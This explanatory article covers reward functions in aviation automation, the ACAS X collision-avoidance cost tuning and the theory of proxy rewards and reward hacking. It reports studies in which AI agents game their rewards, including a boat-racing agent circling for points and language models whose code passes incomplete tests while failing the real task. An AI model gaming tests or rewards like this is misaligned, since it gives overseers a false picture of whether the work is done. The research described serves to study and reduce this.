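# Reward design in aviation AI and the unintended behaviour it can produce

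## Reward functions and the aviation systems that use them

A reward function is a formula that scores what an automated system does. Engineers write it from quantities they can measure, and software searches for the actions or plans with the best score. Airlines have used such software for decades to build crew rosters and set fares, and researchers have applied the same method to collision avoidance and flight control. Some fields use the terms "objective function" or "cost function" instead. A cost function differs from a reward function mostly in sign, so the software minimises it.

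The alternative is to write the behaviour directly as rules. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses such rules to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Kochenderfer (2010), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, noted that engineers had written the rules by hand over many years and that nobody could still justify some of them. Kochenderfer proposed replacing them with logic that a computer would derive from a formula balancing alerts against collisions. People then have to specify only what matters and how much, but anything they leave out of the formula has no influence on the result.

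### An aircraft choosing whether to climb

Suppose a device on an aircraft either issues a "climb" alert to the pilot or gives no alert, once a second, as another aircraft approaches at nearly the same height. The device is called the agent, and the two options are its actions. The state is everything relevant about the moment, here both aircraft's positions and speeds and the time left before they pass. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The reward is a number attached to each step. Here the rewards are penalties, say 1,000 points for a collision and, because alerts distract pilots, 10 for an alert.

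These parts, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the aircraft got there. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the standard formal version. A run through the process earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is

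G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy, J(π), is the average return over all the ways events could unfold under it, and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite when a system runs indefinitely, but it also changes what the system does. With one-second steps and γ at 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in 40 seconds counts for about 15 points now, not much more than the 10 points for an alert. For a short encounter, a designer would normally set γ to 1 to count every second equally, and the examples below do so.

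### Three ways to find the best policy or plan

Dynamic programming starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards. Suppose that, one step before the aircraft pass, the chance of collision is 10% if the system stays silent and 1% if it advises a climb. Staying silent then carries an average penalty of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 points. Advising a climb carries a penalty of 10 for the alert plus an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the remaining collision risk, or 20 in total. The best action is therefore to advise a climb, and 20 becomes the penalty for being in that state.

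One step earlier, if the device stays silent, the aircraft are equally likely to drift safely apart, with no penalty, or to reach the state just described. The average penalty for waiting is therefore 10 points. An immediate alert carries a penalty of 10 points plus a small remaining risk, say 2 points, for a total of 12, so waiting is slightly better. The computer repeats this arithmetic until every state has an action.

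*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the same procedure for ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS. A realistic version needs up to 10 million states, yet an ordinary desktop computer finished the calculation in about ten minutes. The output is a table that the onboard device checks every second. In a simplified version of the problem, the best policy sometimes delayed an alert when the two aircraft were nearly level, for the same reason as in the sums above. The delay followed from the penalties and probabilities, without anyone having written a rule for it, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

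Dynamic programming requires someone to supply those probabilities, but reinforcement learning can train a policy without them by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The agent repeats the encounter many thousands of times, climbing on some runs and staying silent on others, and the training program shifts the policy towards whatever led to lower total cost. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table. Training covers only part of what could happen, so the resulting policy may not be the best one. The policy also inherits the simulator's errors. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed.

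Mathematical optimisation under constraints usually treats the whole plan as one problem. A planner writes the plan as a list of unknown numbers, with a formula to minimise and conditions the numbers must meet. For the climbing aircraft, the unknowns could be its height at each of the next ten minutes. The formula would be fuel burned, and the conditions would be at least 1,000 feet of vertical distance when the aircraft pass and a climb rate of no more than 1,500 feet a minute. A program called a solver then returns the ten heights. In crew scheduling, the unknowns are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a given crew flies a given sequence of flights, and there can be very many of them. For many such problems, the solver can also prove how far its plan is from the best possible one, which reinforcement learning generally cannot do.

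In all three methods the software takes the formula as given. A proof that a plan is optimal is a proof about the score.

### Hard constraints and penalty weights

The 1,000 feet in the last example is a hard constraint, so the solver rejects a plan that passes at a distance of 900 feet, however much fuel it saves. The planner could instead have added a penalty to the formula, with a penalty weight of, for example, $50 for every 100 feet short of 1,000. A plan that passes at 900 feet and saves $60 of fuel would then score better than one that keeps the full distance.

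The weights in a reward function can imply large decisions that nobody consciously made. If the penalty for an alert in the earlier example rises from 10 points to 100, then one step before the aircraft pass, a climb alert has an expected penalty of 110 points, while silence still has one of 100. The best policy is therefore to stay silent despite a 10% chance of collision. At that step, an alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of collision by more than the alert penalty divided by the collision penalty. The higher alert penalty raises this threshold from one percentage point to ten, but an engineer who raised the penalty to reduce distractions might never calculate the threshold.

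Hard constraints rule out such trade-offs, but a plan that just meets the limit is as acceptable as one with a wide margin, so a solver will use up the margin if that saves money. If there are too many constraints, there may also be no plan that satisfies all of them.

Real systems often combine weights with fixed limits. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes ACAS X as selecting the least "costly" action, which depends on weights. But the version for airliners issues no instruction to climb or descend when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet above the ground, however large the penalty for a collision. The limit comes from TCAS, whose designers did not want it to order a manoeuvre away from an aircraft that was parked or on a parallel approach.

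### Intended goals, proxies and reward hacking

The intended goal of a system is what the people responsible for it want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A reward function can include only measurable quantities, so it usually relies on a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the goal. The number of alerts, for instance, is a proxy for the burden on pilots. An alert in quiet cruise adds as much to this number as one during a difficult landing, although the second is much more disruptive.

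Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward in a way that fails the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the usual example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and averaged about 20% more points than human players without having to finish the race.

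The definition of reward hacking does not require intent, though the word "hacking" suggests it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a defect in the learning algorithm.

Researchers differ on how bad a result must be to count as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition, call a proxy reward function and the true one a hackable pair if there are any two policies that they rank in opposite orders. This is a property of the functions, so it can hold even if no system ever goes wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy that people started from. This second definition is easier to apply in aviation, where there is nearly always something to compare with, such as last season's roster or the rule-based device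 already on board. Under it, a new tool that helps, but less than its buyers hoped, does not count as reward hacking. Both definitions depend on stating the true reward, which people often can't do completely in practice.

### Which systems are in service

Airlines use crew schedulers, ticket-pricing systems and tools that repair disrupted timetables in their daily operations, and all of these have a written reward function. Flight-control and air-traffic-control systems trained by reinforcement learning also have one, but they are used mainly in research, much of it in simulation.

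The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a technical standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, in 2020, but as of early 2026 it had not certified any commercial product, according to The Air Current. European law has allowed airliners to carry either ACAS Xa or the existing system since March 2025, FlightGlobal reported, but AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) found no ACAS Xa systems deployed there by June 2026. Cam Morast, a product manager at the avionics maker ACSS, told AIN to expect ACAS Xa between 2035 and 2040, because current US rules will require it only on entirely new aircraft designs. Congress could bring those dates forward.

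The version of ACAS X for large uncrewed aircraft is closer to entering service. ACSS plans to certify its product in 2027, and AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that one developer has finished a round of FAA flight tests near airports. Airliners still use the rules of TCAS, so evidence about how ACAS X behaves on them comes from simulation and testing.

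A newer system, the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), only gives advice. This traffic planning tool predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and identifies flights that could take another route. Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that the FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it was extending it to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres. FAA specialists review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre. The centre passes them to local managers, who decide whether to act. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that human controllers still keep aircraft apart.

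SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The FAA has reported that 180 rerouted flights saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. None of these accounts gives the formula, if there is a single one, that the software uses to rank routes. In October a group of lawmakers asked the FAA how it had tested the tool for safety and trained staff to use it, and Pope notes that the November announcement did not address those questions. Human review is a safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on how well reviewers can recognise bad advice.

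### Reward faults and other faults

Not every failure of an automated system is a failure of its reward function. Suppose the device in the running example stays silent when it should have told the pilot to climb. There are several possible causes:

- **Reward fault.** The cost of an alert was so high that silence had the best score. Everything else worked.
- **Software bug.** The table called for a climb, but an error in the display code lost the message.
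- **Bad data.** The other aircraft reported the wrong height, so the device looked up the wrong state.
- **Overload.** There were too many aircraft nearby to process, and the answer came too late.

One way to tell a reward fault from other faults is to imagine the same formula with perfect code, correct data and unlimited computing power. If the unwanted behaviour would remain, the formula is at fault. Faster computers fix an overload but not a reward fault, which they can make worse because a more thorough search finds more ways to exploit the formula.

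The distinction matters because news reports often blame "the system" for a disruption. On the day the FAA launched SMART, it also paused flights across the Northeast. FedScoop reports that the cause was a construction crew cutting a fibre-optic line in New Jersey, so the pause had nothing to do with any score.

Errors in a system's model of the world can be hard to distinguish from faults in its reward function. In a simplified example published by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the best policy issued no alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision. The model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would incur a penalty without helping. An observer who saw only the missing alerts might conclude that the designers had set the collision penalty too low. When the model allowed for faster responses, the alerts continued closer to the moment of collision,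 without any change to the penalties. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer make the related point that logic optimised for perfectly predictable pilots can become less safe when real pilots behave differently.

Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they treat the sliding robot and the circling boat as examples of the same problem. That is reasonable for a general account of how automated systems go wrong, but an engineer repairing one needs to know whether to change the reward formula or the model of the environment. A new penalty weight would have hidden the mistake about the pilots' five seconds without correcting it.

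## Why improving a proxy can worsen the real outcome

People choose a proxy because it usually tracks the intended goal. An optimiser can find policies that score well on the proxy without achieving the goal, and the score alone doesn't show the failure. The following example is invented.

### A gate-assignment tool scored on taxi time

An airport uses software to assign arriving flights to gates. The software minimises total taxi time, the minutes aircraft spend moving between runway and gate. The managers also care about passengers who miss connecting flights. They would count one missed connection as equal to five minutes of taxiing, but the formula leaves missed connections out. The written objective is therefore to minimise taxi minutes, while the true objective is to minimise taxi minutes plus five times the number of missed connections.

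| Policy | Taxi minutes per day (written cost) | Missed connections per day | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 600 | 20 | 700 |
| Local swaps | 540 | 22 | 650 |
| Nearest gate | 500 | 60 | 800 |

Current practice keeps each airline at its usual gates. Local swaps exchange gates within a terminal when that shortens the taxi route. The nearest-gate policy sends every flight to the free gate closest to the runway exit, even in another terminal, so many passengers with short connections have to change terminals.

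Switching from current practice to local swaps saves 60 taxi minutes and adds two missed connections, which count as 10 minutes, so both the written cost and the true cost fall. Switching from local swaps to the nearest gate saves another 40 minutes but adds 38 missed connections, which count as 190, so the written cost falls while the true cost rises by 150. The software picks the nearest gate because it has the lowest written cost, although it has the highest true cost of the three policies. A manager who had checked only the first change would have had good evidence that lowering the written cost also lowers the true cost.

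### The definition of a hackable proxy

This kind of reversal is what Skalse and colleagues mean by a hackable pair. Formally, a proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. A tie under one function is allowed. When a lower cost counts as a higher return, the two functions here rank local swaps and the nearest gate in opposite orders, so they are not unhackable on a set that contains both policies.

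Skalse and colleagues deliberately did not consider whether any optimiser would move from policy π to policy π′, because nobody can reliably predict which policies reinforcement learning will try or whether it will reach the best one.

Leaving something out of a reward function does not always make it hackable. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never scores more for a result the owner likes less. If it earns a point only for the attic, it scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, omissions are harmless when everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. An airport reward function that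 omits missed connections easily fails this test.

### Why almost no proxy is safe over all policies

The main theorem depends on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. The visit count F(s,a) is the average number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value is then

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a),

summed over all states and actions. The policy determines the counts, and the reward function supplies the weights.

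In the gate example, the sum reduces to two quantities, taxi minutes T and missed connections M. The written cost is T and the true cost is T + 5M. Suppose the software can adjust a policy slightly in any direction. An adjustment that saves one taxi minute and adds one missed connection improves the written cost by 1 but worsens the true cost by 4. Adding missed connections to the formula with a weight of 4 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an adjustment that saves four and a half minutes for each extra missed connection still improves the written cost while worsening the true cost. These reversals disappear only when the formula weights T and M in the same ratio as the true cost.

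Skalse and colleagues proved this in general for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their proof requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which roughly means that it has room for small changes in every direction. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them is trivial. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same value, so it is safe only because the optimiser has nothing to improve.

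The condition holds for the set of all policies that may choose their actions at random, the set of policies that are almost free of randomness, and the set of policies whose score is within some fixed margin of the best. The theorem therefore applies even if a developer assumes that training will produce only high-scoring policies.

### What restricting the set of policies changes

The result is different for a finite list of policies. Suppose the airport can use only the three policies in the table, and the software counts only missed connections beyond 30 a day. Current practice and local swaps both score 0, and the nearest-gate policy scores 30. This score doesn't distinguish between the two better policies, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

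If the airport may also choose between policies at random, the protection no longer holds. If it uses local swaps on nine days out of ten and the nearest gate on the tenth, the average true cost is 665, better than the 700 of current practice, but the average score is 3, worse than 0.

Skalse and colleagues stated a theorem that any finite set of policies allows some proxy that is safe without being trivial or a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. This condition is needed because, with only two policies, any score that separates them either agrees with the true order or reverses it. The correction is small and does not change the broader conclusion.

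A hard constraint can restrict the set of policies. A limit of 30 missed connections a day would exclude the nearest-gate policy, and taxi time would then rank the other two correctly. But a real gate problem has an enormous number of possible plans, and the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, so the one in use may not be safe. *Correlated Proxies* also points out that constraints shift the difficulty to specifying the right constraints.

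Hackability is a weak predictor of failure. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts reversals in both directions. A policy with a low proxy score and an excellent true outcome makes a proxy hackable, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find that policy. Their example of such an unlikely discovery is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

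### The same problem in an imperfect simulator

A policy can also look better than it is because the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation for a fixed reward function and two models of how the world behaves, such as a simulator and reality. The two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When the set of policies leaves room for small changes in every direction, every simulator that does not reproduce the real ranking exactly is exploitable, apart from trivial cases. Restricting the policies to a finite list helps less than it does with rewards, because even then an imperfect simulator that is not exploitable may not exist.

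The paper does offer a guarantee about the size of the reversals. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state. The simulator and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε points each if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. If the error is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps and the condition rules out reversals of more than 0.1 points out of a possible 10. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the horizon to 100 steps, and the condition then rules out only reversals of more than 10 points out of 100. An exact version of the bound is slightly tighter, but a simulator that is accurate enough for a short encounter between two aircraft may still be too inaccurate for planning a whole afternoon's traffic.

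### A definition based on correlation

Nearly every proxy fails Skalse's standard. *Correlated Proxies* instead compares the result with the policy that people started from, which it calls the base policy. It also requires the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations that the base policy visits. This excludes proxies for which a bad result would be expected, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's.

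Taxi time could easily pass the correlation test, because under current practice taxi times and missed connections would both rise on busy days. Records from current practice contain almost no days on which the airport split connecting flights between terminals, so they can't show what happens when it does. The nearest-gate policy counts as reward hacking because its true cost of 800 is above the 700 of current practice. If it caused 38 missed connections instead of 60, its true cost would be 690. The proxy would still be hackable in Skalse's sense, since local swaps have a lower true cost of 650, but the airport would be better off with the software than under current practice.

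In the paper's simulated road-traffic case, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. The two correlate in ordinary driving. The trained policy learned to block the on-ramps with the cars it controlled, so highway traffic moved fast while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to charge the policy for moving into situations that the base policy rarely visits. The training program maximises

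J_proxy(π) − λ√χ²,

where χ² measures how far the policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when a policy spends time in situations that used to be rare. The theory sets λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy, so a proxy with a correlation close to 1 needs little restraint. If the penalised score rises far enough above the base policy's, the mathematics guarantees that the true reward has risen too.

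The experiments compared training on the proxy alone, on the proxy with the penalty, and on the true reward. The figures are true rewards, and values closer to zero are better.

| Simulated task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
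| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks. In the pandemic task it also prevented most of the possible gain, presumably because the best policy lay far from the base policy. These results use whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way and would also have to estimate r.

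*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that trains the policy to do well under the worst of all reward functions with the assumed correlation, rather than under a single proxy. In the paper's experiments, this method had better worst-case results than the earlier penalty. Neither method gives a guarantee for situations that the base policy never visits, because the correlation provides no information about them and the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. If the airport had never sent a connecting flight to the other terminal, its records could not put an upper limit on the harm from doing so.

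### What stronger optimisation does

Suppose the gate software can try only swaps within a terminal. It stops at the local-swaps policy, and the airport is better off. An upgraded version uses the same formula but searches all the gates. It finds the nearest-gate policy, which raises the true cost from 650 to 800.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote flawed reward functions for simulated tasks, including the road traffic, pandemic and insulin problems above, and used them to train agents of varying capability. Some agents had larger neural networks, finer control over their actions, less noise in their observations or longer training. The more capable agents often had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the weaker ones.

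In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed in kind above a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues called these changes phase transitions. They are a problem for testing because good results from one version may be a poor guide to how a slightly more capable version will behave.

The experiments show that the effect exists, but they can't show how common it is. Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in five of the nine settings, but the researchers who ran the experiments had built the flawed proxies by hand. All the tasks were simulations, and the study is more than four years old.

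Most of the later work concerns language models, and its findings are less uniform. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier experiments in which the gap between proxy and true reward grew predictably as optimisation became stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, under its assumptions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It may only rise, only fall, or rise to a "hacking threshold" and then fall.

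A flawed proxy therefore doesn't always make the real outcome worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. If the gate software added 100 to the true cost of every plan, it would still rank the plans correctly, so a more thorough search could only help. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on whether they favour the plans that an optimiser will look for.

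The evidence on the effect of capability is now mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. They measured true success with a complete set that was not used in training. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around training step 100 and then fell to 12%. Larger models produced more solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed the real task. By the end of training, these made up about 8% of solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

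Beigi and colleagues also tried repairing the reward partway through training by switching to the complete tests. The rate of hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the repair did not erase what the model had learned. When they switched back, the rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, although it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend with model size. Their models had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, and a crude reward strongly favoured refusing. The rate of hacking fell from 42.6% in a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% in one with 32 billion, but a separate judging model rated more than half of the largest model's answers as worse than its answers before this training. Improving the reward reduced hacking more than increasing the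 size did. A model with 4 billion parameters had a rate of 16.6% when the reward also compared its answers with a reference.

One possible explanation is that some exploits are harder to learn than others. Refusing everything takes no skill, so a small model learns this immediately. Fooling test software requires some understanding of how the tests work. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

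*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of model strength and amount of search separately. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models lost fewer points on the hidden tests, but letting an agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and sometimes widened it. This gap is a looser measure than a fall below a base policy, since an agent may fail the hidden tests because it can't build a complicated program.

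Extra reinforcement learning may affect how often models exploit their rewards, separately from model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling that had more of this training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, reports exploitation rates of 0.6% and 13.9% in such a comparison. It calls the result suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale, because models also differ in their prompts, design and tasks.

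A larger language model may avoid some exploits because it interprets people's intentions more accurately. Software that assigns gates or crews searches for solutions that score well and does not interpret intentions, so the encouraging results from larger language models probably do not carry over to it.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect endlessly

Some reward hacking comes from extra rewards that designers add to help an agent learn. If a simulator rewards only landing, an untrained agent may never land and so never learn anything. Designers of learned flight controllers often rely on reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way.

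In a simple example, an aircraft can be in one of three states: far from the runway, near the runway or landed. Landing earns 10 points and ends the run. To encourage progress, the designer adds 1 point for every move from far to near. The discount factor γ is 0.99. An aircraft that flies straight in earns 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 points. An aircraft that moves back and forth between far and near earns a point on every second step for as long as the simulation runs. Its discounted total approaches about 50, so the best policy is never to land.

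In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for each move from state s to state s′ under action a the amount

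F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let the potential be 1 near the runway and 0 in the other two states. Moving from far to near now adds 0.99 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 1. The move back comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.99 and the loop's total is zero. Flying straight in also adds 0.99 on the first move and subtracts the same discounted amount on landing, so the two policies differ only in the ordinary landing reward.

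The same cancellation happens on every route because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the sum of discounted bonuses. Over a complete run, with the final state's potential set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total shifts by this same amount, so the order of the policies doesn't change. In Skalse's terms, the shaped reward is equivalent to the original, so this shaping is one of the few non-trivial changes that are safe over all policies.

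*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the condition is necessary when the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves. Any added bonus that does not have this form could then make a worse policy optimal in some environment, though it may be harmless in a particular one, such as one where an aircraft cannot turn back. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described all the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies the same.

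The theorem guarantees that potential-based bonuses don't change which policy is best under the written reward, so they don't fix flaws in that reward. Adding them to the gate software might help it learn faster, but the best policy would still be to choose the nearest gate.

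## Weighing safety against unnecessary alerts in collision avoidance

A collision avoidance system must tell pilots to manoeuvre early enough to prevent a collision, but it should stay silent when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway. ACAS X, the intended successor to the airliner collision avoidance system TCAS, gets its logic from a formula whose costs determine how it balances these aims. The gate software minimised a single cost, but this formula has more than a dozen, and ACAS X's developers have published much of how they chose them.

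In *ACAS X*, Rosenkrans (2014) reports a talk in which Michael Castle, an engineer advising the FAA, said that a system that alerted pilots all the time would in theory be perfectly safe. Real pilots, however, would stop trusting it. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, Smith (2013) notes that pilots who get too many unnecessary alerts may ignore a genuine one, or may follow an unnecessary one and create a new danger.

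More than 80% of TCAS alerts happen in normal operations, when the aircraft are safely apart by design. At San Francisco, 92.6% of the alerts detected between October 2010 and March 2011 came during approaches to parallel runways. Smith reports that frequent alerts on such approaches lead pilots to switch TCAS to a mode that shows traffic but gives no instructions, which removes its main protection. James Kuchar of MIT Lincoln Laboratory says in the laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) that aircraft now fly close together more often than they did when engineers designed TCAS in the 1980s.

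### What each event costs

An advisory is an instruction to the pilot. The mildest advisories are preventive, such as "do not climb", and require no action from a pilot who is already flying level. Corrective advisories tell the pilot to level off, or to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. The system can later strengthen a climb to 2,500 feet a minute, weaken it, or reverse it into a descent. A crossing advisory takes the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, so a pilot may have to descend towards an aircraft below.

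*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) lists 17 costs from one stage of development. The most serious event, a near mid-air collision, has a cost of 1. In these studies, a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The table shows some of the other costs, each with the probability of a near mid-air collision that would have the same expected cost.

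| Event | Cost | Equivalent probability of a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 100% |
| New alert | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Reversal | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| Weakening | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Crossing when more than 500 feet apart in height | 0.01 | 1% |
| Corrective advisory when more than 1,000 feet apart in height | 0.03 | 3% |

With these penalties, a new alert is worth its basic penalty if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. In Castle's simplified example, the penalty for an alert is one hundredth of the penalty for a near collision, which raises the threshold to one percentage point.

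The penalties are added together, so comparing them individually can mislead. Strengthening an advisory has a slightly larger individual penalty than reversing it, although pilots find reversals surprising and possibly confusing. But the formula also penalises changes in vertical speed. Strengthening a climb from 1,500 to 2,500 feet a minute changes the target by 1,000, while reversing it to a descent of 1,500 changes it by 3,000. The reversal may therefore have the larger total penalty.

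Asmar and Kochenderfer effectively prohibited some changes of advisory by giving them a penalty of 1, the same as for a certain near collision, so the system can never gain by making one. They also gave a reward of one billionth for every second without an alert, which encourages the system to end an alert once the danger has passed. Over the 40 seconds that the calculation covers, this reward adds up to at most 0.00000004, so it can't outweigh the main penalties as a badly designed shaping bonus can.

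### From the costs to a table on the aircraft

The calculation describes an encounter by five variables. Asmar and Kochenderfer allowed 31 values for the difference in height, 25 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 41 for the time left until a possible near collision, and 19 for the state of the current advisory, which makes about 15 million combinations.

In the dynamic programming, the lowest expected cost with k one-second steps to go is

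J_k(s) = min over a of [ C(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) J_{k−1}(s′) ].

C(s,a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s. T(s,a,s′) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and J_{k−1}(s′) is the lowest expected cost from there on. The computer stores the value in brackets for every permitted action.

The five variables don't include the aircraft's horizontal positions, because that would have made the table too large. Instead, the calculation treats the time left as known and counts it down, although either aircraft may turn. In flight, the software estimates how likely each possible time is and averages the stored costs, weighted by those probabilities.

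The device on the aircraft then compares the expected costs of the available actions. In an example from Castle's talk, giving no alert had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off had a cost of 0.1, so the system issued an instruction to level off. To allow for measurement errors, the device looks up costs for a set of possible aircraft positions and speeds, and weights them by probability.

The device also adds penalties during flight that are not in the table. The table depends only on the present state, so penalizing something that happened ten seconds ago would require another variable and a much larger table. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's design, restarting an alert within 10 seconds of ending the last one adds an extra penalty of 0.05, which is 20 times the basic penalty for a new alert.

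Other penalties applied during flight are infinite, which makes them hard constraints. One blocks all advisories for the first three seconds after the device starts tracking an aircraft, while its measurements settle. Another blocks them near the ground. An aircraft that has just taken off gets no advisories until it passes 1,100 feet, and a descending aircraft stops getting them at 900 feet. The gap between the two heights keeps alerts from repeatedly switching on and off.

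### Nine rounds of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team at Lincoln Laboratory adjusted the costs for ACAS X in nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a table and tested it and TCAS in the same simulated encounters. They then ranked the areas where ACAS X performed badly and changed the costs responsible or added new ones. The most recent revision of TCAS had taken nearly six years, though it made only a few changes to the rules.

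The team estimated safety using millions of encounters generated by a model of US air traffic, which was based on nine months of radar data. To count alerts, they simulated more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They also examined hundreds of encounters one by one.

All nine versions had a much lower overall collision risk than TCAS, and the early ones also alerted less often. A team that looked only at those two measures could have stopped after the first round.

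But the first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds, or about once every two seconds, and still failed to resolve the conflict. Asmar and Kochenderfer assumed that a pilot takes three seconds to react to a changed instruction, so each one would have been out of date before a typical pilot acted on it.

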